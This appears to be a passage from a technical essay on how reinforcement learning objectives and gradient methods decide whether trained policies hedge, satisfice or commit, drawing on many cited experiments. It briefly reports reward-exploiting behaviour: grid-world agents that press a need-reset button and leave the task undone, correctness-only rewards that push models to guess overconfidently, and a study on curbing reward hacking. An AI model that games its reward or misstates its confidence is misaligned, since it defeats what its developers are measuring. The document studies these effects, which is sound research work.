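Here $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation. Training and selection can follow the same equation and still favour different behaviour, because expected reward is averaged over image days and script days before it enters the equation.

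With a reward of 1 for the right repair and 0 for the wrong one, repairing images earns 0.8 on average and repairing scripts earns 0.2. The log-odds of repairing images therefore rise by 0.6 per unit of time. A policy that starts at 50% reaches 65% at time 1, about 95% at time 5 and 99.8% at time 10. It passes 80%, the best split for the lineage, at about time 2.3, and its log-odds keep rising at the same rate. Lee and Ryu prove that the natural policy gradient approaches the highest expected total reward available to policies that give every action a nonzero probability. Their proof covers policies stored as tables and rewards without discounting. Language-model training also usually scores episodes without discounting.

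Shared risk doesn't change this. Suppose training updates the policy once a day, and every episode in a day's batch has the same fault. An image day raises the log-odds of repairing images by $\eta$, and a script day lowers them by $\eta$. After ten days, two of them script days, the log-odds have risen by $6\eta$, as they would have if each batch had contained a mixture of faults. One image day is enough to reverse the effect of a script day. Hedging would help only if the rewards themselves compounded or the training method copied and discarded whole policies, as evolutionary methods can.

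### The ordinary policy gradient

Most training doesn't use the natural gradient in this exact form. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that the ordinary gradient includes an extra factor. When a policy stores one adjustable score per action and converts the scores into probabilities in the usual way, each score changes by the action's advantage *times its current probability*. The scores of rare actions therefore change slowly, and learning also slows as the policy nears certainty. With the single parameter from the earlier example of stopping and continuing, the image-repair policy takes about 41 units of time instead of 5 to reach 95%, but it still approaches 100%.

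The extra factor makes a learner slow to return to an action it rarely plays, even after that action becomes the best one. Hennes and colleagues show this with a game in which the learner has to match an opponent who plays heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, the learner rarely plays tails, so the ordinary gradient raises the probability of tails only slowly. When they added a third action that always loses, the learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall stayed constant for a learner that followed the replicator update.

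This is a mild version of what happens to the all-images lineage on a script day. The policy loses reward, perhaps for a long while, but its probability of playing tails never reaches zero, so training can raise that probability again as long as tails sometimes comes up in the sampled episodes.

### Policies that earn the same reward

If two policies earn the same reward, the natural gradient keeps the ratio of their probabilities fixed while both become more likely relative to any policy that earns less. Suppose a pass/fail reward has a target of 200 milliseconds, and the starting model stops at 180 milliseconds three times as often as it continues to 120. If both always pass, the model will still stop at 180 three times as often once training has removed everything that fails. Whether it satisfices on speed or maximizes it then depends on the starting model, not the reward.

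Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient, unlike the natural gradient, increases the relative lead of whichever policy began ahead among equally rewarded policies in a mixture. Suppose a failing policy starts with 80% of the weight, and two policies that always succeed start with 15% and 5%. When the natural gradient has cut the failing policy to 10%, the other two have 67.5% and 22.5%, which is still a ratio of three to one. At the same point under the ordinary gradient, they have about 83% and 7%. Real training also estimates its gradients from a limited number of episodes, so chance can change the proportions.

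Barzdukas and colleagues built language models that behave like such mixtures. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer multiple-choice questions as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses questions labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The probability of answering as Alice rose to nearly 1. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A, and fell from 40% to zero when the same questions were labelled B. A version with 27 billion parameters followed the same pattern.

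The model could still answer. Training had changed the proportions of two policies it already contained, much as selection changes a population, and Alice's refusals became more common along with Alice's correct answers. The experimenters designed these policies to be easy to tell apart, though, and an ordinary model may not contain such distinct policies.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a test of equal rewards. The starting mixture gave 80% of its weight to a policy that answers only questions labelled 2024, 15% to one that also answers 2025, and 5% to one that answers 2026 as well. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions rewards the last two equally. Afterwards the model did better on 2025 questions but still did badly on 2026 questions, as one would expect if the 15% policy had displaced the 5% policy. However, the researchers measured accuracy using only the model's most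 probable output, which would hide the smaller policy even if the ratio between the two had stayed at three to one. The result therefore shows that the starting mixture matters, but not that training increased that ratio.

### Small networks trained on rewards or on predictions

Brennan and colleagues tested matching against commitment in small neural networks. Each network took two numbers describing a situation, the stakes of the task and the stakes of the rule of conduct, and output a probability of doing the task. In 84 of the 144 situations, each action was sometimes the rewarded one. In the other 60, only following the rule ever earned a reward.

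Some networks learned with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, receiving 1 when they chose the rewarded action and 0 otherwise. Others learned to predict which action would be rewarded, and took each action with the probability they had predicted for it. Both kinds had the same information, because there were only two actions, so knowing which one an agent took and whether it was rewarded is enough to identify the rewarded action. Some networks trained only on the newest observation, while others also replayed their whole history.

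The yardstick was *growth regret*, the amount by which a policy's long-run growth rate would fall short of the best one if it governed a lineage under shared risk. For the 80:20 repair problem it is:

$$R(f) = 0.8 \log\frac{0.8}{f} + 0.2 \log\frac{0.2}{1-f}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the policy matches the frequencies. At $f = 0.95$ it is 0.14, which means that the lineage falls behind the best one by 13% a day. At $f = 0.999$ it is 0.88, and at $f = 1$ it is infinite. After 20,000 generations the networks had these regrets, averaged over situations:

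| What the network learned from | Newest observation only | Whole history |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for its own actions | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Predicting the rewarded action | 0.13 | 0.0011 |

The predictor with full replay nearly matched the frequencies and did better than a simple counting rule, at 0.0048. The REINFORCE networks moved towards always taking whichever action succeeded more often, and their regret was still rising. This doesn't mean they learned badly, because growth regret penalizes success at the objective they had. In the repair problem, a policy that takes the action that is right more often 99.9% of the time is right on 79.9% of days but has a large growth regret, while the matching policy is right on 68% and has none.

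The predictor without replay did much worse than the one with it, because each update pulled it towards the latest outcome. Matching the outcome frequencies therefore requires an objective that rewards it and learning from enough past outcomes to estimate those frequencies.

The researchers then moved the networks to an environment that rewarded only the task. In the 60 situations where the rule had always been right, the REINFORCE network without replay went from always following the rule to always breaking it within about 10 further exposures per situation. A lineage that always followed the rule would have died out after one exposure. With full replay, the REINFORCE network kept following the rule throughout the test because its updates still used the old outcomes.

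These networks had two hidden layers of 32 units, and the experimenters trained each one from five random starting points. The networks learned behavior close to what the formulas imply, so the experiment mainly confirms that small networks can approach the optimum of whichever objective they are trained on. Brennan and colleagues say the experiment does not establish that the same mechanisms govern deployed language models.

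### Prediction loss and long-run growth

The predictor's success follows from the form of its loss. A network that predicts the day's fault, and assigns probability $f$ to images, has this average *prediction loss*:

$$L(f) = -0.8 \log f - 0.2 \log(1-f)$$

Apart from the constant $\log 2$, this is the lineage's growth rate with the sign reversed, so minimizing the loss and maximizing growth give the same answer. A predictor that gives zero probability to something that then happens has an infinite loss, which corresponds to extinction.

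If $\theta$ is the log-odds of $f$, gradient descent on the prediction loss and gradient ascent on expected reward change it at these rates:

$$\text{prediction: } 0.8 - f \qquad\qquad \text{reward: } 0.6\,f(1-f)$$

If one option is correct 80% of the time, training a model to predict the correct option leads it to assign that option a probability of 80%, while training it on reward pushes it toward choosing that option 100% of the time. Both methods use gradient descent, so gradient descent doesn't by itself determine whether a policy hedges or commits.

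Selection can also reweight lineages exactly as Bayes' rule reweights hypotheses. Suppose there are lineages with every possible split, all equally common at first, and none ever changes its split. After eight image days and two script days, each lineage's size is proportional to $f^8(1-f)^2$, which is also the probability that a forecaster who always assigned probability $f$ to images would have given to that sequence of days. The average share repairing images has risen from 50% to 75%. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) develops this formal analogy between selection and inference.

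In language model training, pretraining is the stage that resembles the multiplicative growth of a lineage. A pretrained model minimizes prediction loss, so if 80% of writers continue a sentence one way and 20% another, its best policy is to give the two continuations those same probabilities. Reinforcement learning then trains the model toward whichever continuation scores higher.

### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

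A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses the prediction loss to derive that pretrained models should be calibrated even about the meaning of their answers, with different wordings of the same answer counted together. This requires that the questions resemble the training data and that the model can predict from a question alone how likely it is to give each answer. The theory does not predict calibration after reinforcement learning, or when the model reasons at length before it answers.

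*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B with a common policy-gradient method that rewarded only correct answers. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy improved by less than confidence did, so calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

The direction is what the reward argument predicts, but most of the error was there at the start. Qwen3-8B had also already gone through post-training, so this isn't a clean comparison with a pretrained model. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 also recorded worse calibration after instruction tuning, according to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence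 calibration* (2026) notes that researchers have found pretrained models overconfident too.

Stronger evidence comes from changing only the reward. A reward for correctness alone encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains, and gives it no reason to report its uncertainty honestly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a second term, the *Brier score*, which penalizes the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the result. Suppose a model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 1, the penalty averages 0.30 and the total reward 0.40. If it states 0.7, the penalty averages 0.21 and the total reward 0.49. The correctness reward alone would average 0.70 in both cases.

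In that paper's experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while the version with the Brier score improved it and kept accuracy high. The best policy under the combined reward mixes the two behaviours from the small-network experiment, because it gives the most probable answer and its stated confidence matches the frequencies.

### Diversity before and after reinforcement learning

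Repeated attempts at one problem show whether a model always uses the same approach. Suppose the web-page agent gets 64 attempts at each page and needs only one success. If it always repairs images, it fixes 80% of pages however many attempts it has. If it repairs images 80% of the time, it fixes only 68% of pages on the first attempt but almost every page within 64. All the attempts at a page face the same fault, so they resemble copies under shared risk. Researchers call the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts *pass@64*.

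Reinforcement learning does not always reduce the share of problems a model can solve in many attempts, and the starting model affects whether it does. *PRISM* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with a method that injects noise during training to keep outputs varied, and then applies reinforcement learning to both models. On mathematics, pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, rose for both. On code, it fell for the ordinary model in all four settings, while for the PRISM model it rose in three and fell slightly in the fourth.

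*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed several versions of a model through each stage of training. After *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates chosen examples, the version trained to reason at length kept only 36% of the pretrained model's diversity on school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning then increased its diversity on most tasks. For the version trained to follow instructions, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the original diversity on the same problems, which the paper attributes to the reward concentrating probability on the dominant correct strategy. A third version, which skipped supervised fine-tuning, kept at least 71% of the diversity on every task, with a median of 94%.

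This complicates the simple view that pretraining spreads a model's probability over many outputs and reinforcement learning concentrates it on a few. Supervised fine-tuning uses prediction loss, which favours matching the distribution of the examples, but a model that matches a narrow set of examples will become narrow. The third version's results fit the theory better, since training should concentrate a policy only where the reward differs between its options. On creative writing, which its reward didn't cover, the third version kept nearly all of the original diversity. Some loss of diversity also comes from removing wrong answers, which does no harm.

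*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) argues that diversity collapses in reinforcement learning regardless of the algorithm or implementation. Developers can counter this with a bonus for randomness or a penalty for drifting from the starting model, though the paper notes that these can make training unstable or limit the gain in reward.

With the drift penalty, the optimal policy is mixed, but it is not generally a matching policy. Under a standard formula that Brennan and colleagues apply to their two-action setting, the optimal policy's log-odds equal the starting model's log-odds plus $\gamma$ times the difference in reward between the actions. A larger $\gamma$ means a weaker penalty. Training with the natural policy gradient would produce the same policy if it stopped at time $\gamma$. If the starting model repairs images half the time and images are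 at fault on 80% of days, the optimal policy with a $\gamma$ of 2.31 repairs images 80% of the time. With the same penalty, the policy repairs images 86% of the time when they are at fault on 90% of days, and 61% of the time when they are at fault on 60%.

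## Whether thresholds and ruin return in training

Maximizing expected reward does not generally favor policies that hedge or stop at a good-enough reward. But training becomes somewhat more like a struggle to survive when the reward has a pass mark, when failure ends an episode, or when rewards multiply from one step to the next.

### What a pass mark changes

Suppose the web-page agent has to choose between two repairs. One always saves 10 milliseconds. The other saves 30 half the time and nothing the other half. Which one training favours depends on the reward:

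| Reward | Sure repair | Gamble | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per millisecond saved | 10 | 15 | the gamble |
| 1 for saving at least 8, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 | the sure repair |
| 1 for saving at least 20, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 | the gamble |

A pass mark of 10 or less favours the sure repair, and a mark above 10 but no higher than 30 favours the gamble. So whether a pass mark makes an agent cautious depends on how high it is, as with the forager's energy requirement.

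*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that under a pass/fail reward, expected reward equals the probability of passing. The agent gains from every increase in its chance of passing, but gains nothing by exceeding the mark. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that all policies that always pass earn the same expected reward.

Pass/fail rewards therefore meet two conditions of the argument for robust satisficing: a surplus is worthless, and the agent can't carry it into the next episode. On some tasks, but not all, the requirement is also low compared with what the agent can achieve. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that a model must already pass some of the time to have correct answers to learn from. Tasks it always passes teach it nothing either. The model therefore learns only from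 tasks it sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and on those the safer option may or may not be more likely to pass.

### How much one more percent is worth

Davis and Recht show that several methods for training language models on pass/fail rewards all raise some increasing function $h$ of the probability $p$ of passing, averaged over questions $x$:

$$J_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(p(x))\right]$$

For REINFORCE, $h(p) = p$. In *rejection sampling*, the model attempts each question several times and learns to imitate the attempts that passed, and $h$ is close to $\log p$. GRPO, a policy-gradient method, divides each advantage by the spread of rewards among several attempts at the same question, and its $h$ is close to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

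If one parameter sets the log-odds of passing, the push towards passing is $h'(p)\,p(1-p)$:

| Chance of passing | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The push toward higher reliability weakens as the agent becomes more reliable but reaches zero only at certainty, so none of these methods has a lower threshold at which the push stops. It weakens most slowly under GRPO, where at 99% reliability it is still a fifth as strong as at 50%.

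Davis and Recht argue that the choice of $h$ makes no difference to the best policy if the network is flexible enough, because the best policy passes every question under all of them. It does matter if the agent can't tell the questions apart. Go back to the slow pages, where images are at fault in 80% of cases and scripts in 20%, and the agent repairs images with probability $f$. The three methods then maximize:

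$$\begin{aligned}
\text{REINFORCE:}\quad & 0.8f + 0.2(1-f) \\
\text{rejection sampling:}\quad & 0.8\log f + 0.2\log(1-f) \\
\text{GRPO:}\quad & 1.6\arcsin\sqrt{f} + 0.4\arcsin\sqrt{1-f}
\end{aligned}$$

The first and third are highest when the agent always repairs images. For the third, this is because $\arcsin\sqrt{1-f}$ equals $\pi/2 - \arcsin\sqrt{f}$, which reduces the sum to $1.2\arcsin\sqrt{f}$ plus a constant. The second is highest at $f = 0.8$ and, apart from a constant, equals the long-run growth rate of a lineage under shared risk. A training method that scores each question by the logarithm of the chance of passing can therefore favour the same hedging as evolution, even though no policy dies or multiplies.

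This requires enough attempts at each question. With $M$ attempts, Davis and Recht's exact formula for rejection sampling has the slope $h'(p) = (1-(1-p)^M)/p$. In the repair problem, the best policy with 4 attempts or fewer always repairs images. With 8 attempts it repairs them 84% of the time, and with 16 about 80%. An agent that nearly always repairs images will rarely pass a script page in a few attempts. The method skips any page with no passes, so the agent rarely learns from script pages.

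A newer method called MaxRL aims to maximize $\log p$ directly. According to *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the probability of passing at least once in $k$ attempts, for $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, with weights $1/k$. This also shows why MaxRL favours variety, since a second attempt adds little if it always repeats the first.

### Failures that end an episode

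Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps and so earns 80 points a trip. The direct route averages about 89, but a robot that always takes it will almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

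It may seem that expected reward is the wrong objective here, but the result depends on what counts as an episode. If an episode has $N$ trips and ends early when the robot is lost, the direct route earns $8910\,(1-0.99^N)$ on average and the safe route earns $80N$:

| Trips per episode | Direct route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 80 |
| 10 | 852 | 800 |
| 100 | 5,649 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | 8,910 | 80,000 |

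With 23 or more trips per episode, the safe route has the higher expected reward, so ordinary training would favour it. With one trip per episode, each new episode starts with an intact robot, so losing a robot means losing only one delivery. Discounting has a similar effect to short episodes. If the robot could make deliveries forever, but each trip counted for less than about 92% as much as the one before, the direct route would have the higher expected discounted reward.

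So in training, "death" costs whatever reward would have followed in the same episode. It doesn't remove the policy.

Long tasks with a pass/fail reward at the end have this structure too. Suppose each of the web-page agent's 50 steps has a 1% chance of breaking the site beyond repair. Even if everything else goes well, the agent passes only $0.99^{50}$, or 61%, of the time. Halving the risk per step raises that to 78%. Since the reward doesn't increase with speed, the agent loses no reward by taking slower, safer steps, as long as it finishes in time.

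### When rewards multiply

Averages can be more misleading when each gain or loss is a percentage of what the agent already has. In an example that Baumann and colleagues use, an agent starts with 100 points and repeatedly bets all its points on a fair coin. Heads adds 50% and tails takes away 40%, so the average grows by 5% a round.

After two rounds the agent has 225, 90, 90 or 36 points, with equal probability. The average is 110.25, but three of the four outcomes are below the starting 100. One head and one tail multiply the total by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so a typical run shrinks by about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average is about 13,150 points and the median is about half a point. After 1,000 rounds, only about one run in 7,000 ends with more points than it started with.

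If the agent can bet just a fraction $F$ of its points, its average still grows fastest when it bets everything, but its long-run growth rate is:

$$g(F) = \tfrac12\log(1+0.5F) + \tfrac12\log(1-0.4F)$$

A typical run grows fastest at $F = 0.25$, by about 0.6% a round. At $F = 0.5$ it does not grow, and above that it shrinks.

In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on this game with proximal policy optimization and ran it 100 times for 1,000 rounds each. The median result was 0.00025 points. They trained another agent with the change in the logarithm of its points as the reward, and its median was 5,645. In a million runs, though, the first agent averaged about 48,000, well above the second agent's average of 15,883 over 100 runs. So the first agent had learned to do roughly what it was rewarded for, which was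 to raise the average even though this lowered the score in nearly every run.

Rewards that multiply can therefore bring back the conflict between doing well on average and doing well in a typical run, but ordinary training still optimizes the average. Getting a cautious policy requires changing the reward or the way the agent trains.

### Training for the typical run

The logarithm works for the coin toss because it turns multiplication into addition. When nobody knows how rewards build up, Baumann and colleagues' 2023 method estimates a suitable transformation from the data. It measures how much the agent's total fluctuates at each level, then rescales the total so that the fluctuations are equally large at every level. On the coin toss, this gave a median of about 17,500 points. The method needs a whole run of returns to estimate the transformation, so it doesn't suit algorithms that update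 after every step.

They also trained agents on two standard control tasks and then changed the equipment. When they doubled the length of a pole the agent had to balance, the transformed agent did slightly better than the ordinary one. When they lengthened part of a robot arm by 50%, the ordinary agent ended up near the lowest possible reward, while the transformed one still worked. With five runs per method, this is a proof of concept, but it suggests that the transformation can help when the environment changes after training.

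A second method keeps the average and adds the growth rate to it. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, maximize

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] + \lambda\, G_\infty$$

where $G_\infty$ is the long-run growth rate and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Their estimate of growth is based on the geometric mean. It adds up the rewards in a window of $N$ steps and takes the $N$th root, keeping the sign. In a window of two steps, a total of 100 counts as 10 and a total of 4 counts as 2, so very large rewards lose much of their pull.

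The method beat ordinary multi-step learning at landing a simulated spacecraft for every nonzero $\lambda$ tested, and at balancing a pole for most of those values. But the pole task gives a fixed reward of +1 for each step that the pole stays up. Because these rewards add up instead of multiplying, the improvement may come from damping large totals and not from estimating growth. The theory also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent ruin like that of the destroyed robot.

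The third method leaves the reward unchanged and makes the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode, carrying its total forward. Over a long episode, the lucky runs that keep the average high become so rare that training almost never encounters them, and the agent learns from typical runs. The gamble still has the higher true average, so the agent's caution comes from the limited sample. In the 2026 review, Baumann and colleagues note that all three methods have so far worked only in fairly simple environments.

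### A bounded reward with a reset button

Another proposal for avoiding extreme behaviour is to give an agent needs that it can fill, which limits the reward it can get from them. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether such a reward can be exploited. The agents had to find a key in a small grid world, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earned up to 1 point, and slower agents earned less.

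The agents also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and crept upwards at every step. The agent's *drive* $D$ was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 0.75, and every reduction in drive earned a reward of the same size. Over an episode these rewards cancel in pairs:

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75$$

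No behaviour can get more than 0.75 from the needs. Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents with this action learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. In a second task, agents with the action succeeded in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 for those without it.

The agents would have earned more by solving the task. An agent that never reaches the goal gets at most 0.75, and the agents with the reset typically got about 0.7. In all 200 layouts checked, an agent could get at least 1.46 by pressing the reset once or twice and also going to the goal.

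These agents don't seem to have learned much of a policy, so the fact that they kept their needs low and left the task undone is not good evidence of satisficing. In all four settings of the main task, they chose among their seven actions almost at random. In one setting they pressed the reset on only 6% of steps, less than the 14% expected by chance. Nearly all of them reached the goal at some point early in training, but of the 77 that did so and later failed, only 7 had partly learned to reach it before failing.

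Metoyer's suggested explanation, which the experiments didn't test, is that an almost random policy presses the reset often enough to collect nearly all of the bounded reward. After that, there is little left to learn from the needs, and the frequent small rewards from resetting drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. A comparison on the same 20 random seeds gives some support to this:

| Reward | Runs solved, out of 20 |
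|---|---|
| Task only | 11 |
| Task and needs | 20 |
| Task and needs, free reset | 1 |
| Task and needs, reset costs 0.01 | 3 |
| Task and needs, reset costs 0.1 | 20 |
| Task and needs, reset costs 1 | 20 |

The needs helped until the agents could fill them by pressing a button. An agent acting at random for 640 steps would press the button about 91 times. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, it would lose about 0.9, which is roughly the reward available from the needs. With a penalty of 0.1, it would lose about 9, so acting at random is a very bad policy, and all 20 runs solved the task. Metoyer had predicted that most would still fail at the higher penalty.

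A limit on reward therefore removes the incentive to sacrifice the task for the needs, but doesn't guarantee that training finds the better policy. It is unclear how far this result extends, because Metoyer used one learning algorithm with mostly fixed settings. The bonus for randomness was one of the fixed settings, and it could well matter for agents that stay close to random.

### Caution from bad luck

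An agent can also become cautious because of how it gathers experience, even if its reward has no threshold and no failure is fatal. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) explains this as the *hot stove effect*. A learner tends to avoid an option after a bad experience, and so never finds out that it was unlucky. After a good experience it tries the option again and corrects its estimate if it was too high, so underestimates last longer than overestimates.

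Suppose an agent choosing between the same two repairs gets a reward of 1 for each millisecond saved. It tries each repair once, then always picks the one with the higher average reward so far, or the gamble if they tie. If the gamble's first result is 0, the agent never tries it again. If the first result is 30, the agent keeps choosing the gamble until the gamble's average falls below 10.

To find how often this happens, give the gamble a score that rises by 2 whenever it saves 30 milliseconds and falls by 1 whenever it saves nothing. Its average is below 10 exactly when the score is negative. Let $q$ be the probability that the score ever falls 1 point below where it started. Half the time this happens on the first try. The other half, the score rises by 2 and has to fall by 3, one point at a time, so:

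$$q = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 q^3$$

The solution below 1 is $q = (\sqrt5 - 1)/2$, or about 0.62. So about 62% of these agents end up permanently with the repair that saves 10 milliseconds, although the gamble saves 15 on average. They are trying to maximize the average, and most would switch if someone made them try the gamble another hundred times. But an observer who saw only their choices might conclude that they valued safety or were content with 10.

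The 2024 paper shows that the bias appears even if a bad impression only makes the learner sample an option less, without giving it up completely. It also reports that the effect has good experimental support in people, and that psychologists have used it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. The same kind of sampling could explain the preference for a reliable food source in the animal evidence.

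### Committing too early

Policy gradients learn from actions that the current policy chose, so even though they don't keep a running average for each action, an action favored by early luck can be chosen more and more often. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, studied this in a setting where each action has a fixed positive reward. When computed exactly, the natural policy gradient reaches the best action faster than the ordinary policy gradient. But when it is estimated from sampled actions, it can settle on any action, including the worst.

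In their version of the sampled update, the chosen action's score rises by its reward divided by its probability. Suppose stopping earns 0.6 and continuing earns 0.8, each starts at 50%, and the step size is 1. If the agent happens to stop first, the score for stopping rises by $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$, and its probability rises to 77%. If it stops again, the probability rises to 88%, then 93%, and so on. The chance that the agent never once tries continuing is:

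$$0.50 \times 0.77 \times 0.88 \times 0.93 \times \dots \approx 0.29$$

So at least 29% of such runs get stuck on the inferior action. The ordinary gradient avoids this because its steps shrink as the policy becomes more certain, which leaves time to sample the alternative. Mei and colleagues prove that it approaches the best action in this setting, and *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that it has zero probability of settling on a worse one.

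According to Mei and colleagues, an algorithm without outside information about which action is best faces a trade-off. It can either be certain to converge to the best action, with an error that shrinks no faster than one over the number of steps, or converge faster but sometimes fail. Training several copies from different starting points reduces the risk that all of them fail. If each copy has an independent 30% chance of failing, five copies will all fail only about 0.2% of the time.

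Subtracting the average reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but the number subtracted affects how quickly a policy trained on sampled actions commits to one of them. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) finds that the policy commits early when this number is low, because most actions become more likely once sampled, and that it keeps moving away from actions it has just tried when the number is high. In the example above, subtracting 0.7 would make stopping less likely after the agent tried it, because its reward of 0.6 is below 0.7.

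None of this particularly favours safe actions, since a policy can commit early to a reckless action as well as to a careful one. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) points out that once a policy has fully committed to a wrong answer, a pass/fail reward doesn't move it away from that answer, because every sample earns the same 0. An agent stuck like this may miss out on reward throughout training without stopping at a threshold, hedging or protecting itself from anything.

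### Robust weights and robust choices

Some training methods do favour a kind of robustness. An *evolution strategy* makes many copies of a network, adds random noise to each copy's parameters, tests them all, and moves the original's parameters towards those of the copies that did best. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, point out that this maximizes the average reward of all the copies, not the reward of the original.

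Suppose one setting of the parameters earns 10, but only 20% of its noisy copies also earn 10 and the rest earn 0. Another setting earns 8, and so do all its copies. The copies of the first average 2 and those of the second average 8, so the evolution strategy selects the second, even though the first earns more without noise. In one of Lehman and colleagues' artificial examples, where the reward is high in a ring around a hole, the method puts the original network in the hole because most of its copies then land on the ring.

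They also tested this on a simulated humanoid learning to walk. They took ten networks from each of three training methods, all walking about equally well, and added noise to the parameters. Networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their performance than networks from a policy-gradient method or a genetic algorithm. The policy-gradient networks were more robust than those from the genetic algorithm, although their training had not randomly perturbed the parameters.

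The effect depends on the amount of noise. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to networks with billions of parameters and found it competitive with GRPO for training a language model to reason. They also prove that the update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of parameters $d$ grows, if the noise shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt d$. For a billion parameters, $1/\sqrt d$ is about 0.00003, so an evolution strategy with noise well below that may favour much the same policies as gradient descent.

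Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) show in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* that a simple evolutionary algorithm, which tries random changes and keeps the best, approaches a gradient step when the changes are small and the population is large. The label "evolutionary" is therefore a poor guide to which policies a method selects. How the method averages and how much noise it has matter more.

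Ordinary gradient descent may itself favor robust parameters, because it estimates each step from a small, noisy batch of data. According to the *flat minima* hypothesis, this noise drives training away from solutions that a small change in the parameters would ruin, and the flatter solutions that remain work better on new data. Kucharavy and colleagues note counterexamples, and their results suggest that flatness is more closely related to the network recognizing the same features in redundant ways than to how well it generalizes.

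Even if training favours flat solutions, they protect against changes in the weights, not the errors that robust satisficing addresses, such as a faulty measurement. Suppose the web-page agent still stops at 180 milliseconds after someone adds noise to its parameters. If the timing tool reads 30 milliseconds too low, the page really takes 210, and the agent fails however flat the solution is. The two kinds of protection do overlap somewhat. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts a proof that a policy in a flat region can tolerate limited changes to its actions, since a change in parameters acts through a change in actions. Lehman and colleagues raise the possibility that such policies also cope better with noise in the environment, but they leave the question open.

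Training can make a policy robust to errors about the world more directly by including those errors in the objective. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zou, 2022) does this for a mismatch between a simulator and the real environment. For errors in the reward, *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) shows that a policy trained with certain terms added to the objective, such as a bonus for randomness, is also the best policy against a worst-case version of the reward.

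Worst-case training fixes the size of the error and maximizes the result, so it still isn't quite robust satisficing. The forager that needs 240 joules expects 600 from staying and 660 from moving, after subtracting the 60 it uses to move. If both patches could yield up to 30% less than estimated, staying would provide at least 420 joules and moving at least 444, so a worst-case maximizer moves. A robust satisficer stays, because staying would still provide 240 joules with a 60% error, while moving can tolerate only a 58% error. Worst-case training would produce that choice if the reward also had a threshold at 240 joules and the training allowed for errors of about 59%. In the worst case, staying would then meet the threshold with 246 joules, and moving would miss it with 235.

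## Whether trained networks contain heuristics or search

Two agents can make the same choices but compute them differently. If the web-page agent stops at 180 milliseconds, it might have predicted what each remaining repair would do, or it might have learned to stop when the testing tool prints "passed". Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of what networks compute internally, try to distinguish these possibilities by looking for representations of future actions inside the network and then changing them.

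### Reading a plan and changing it

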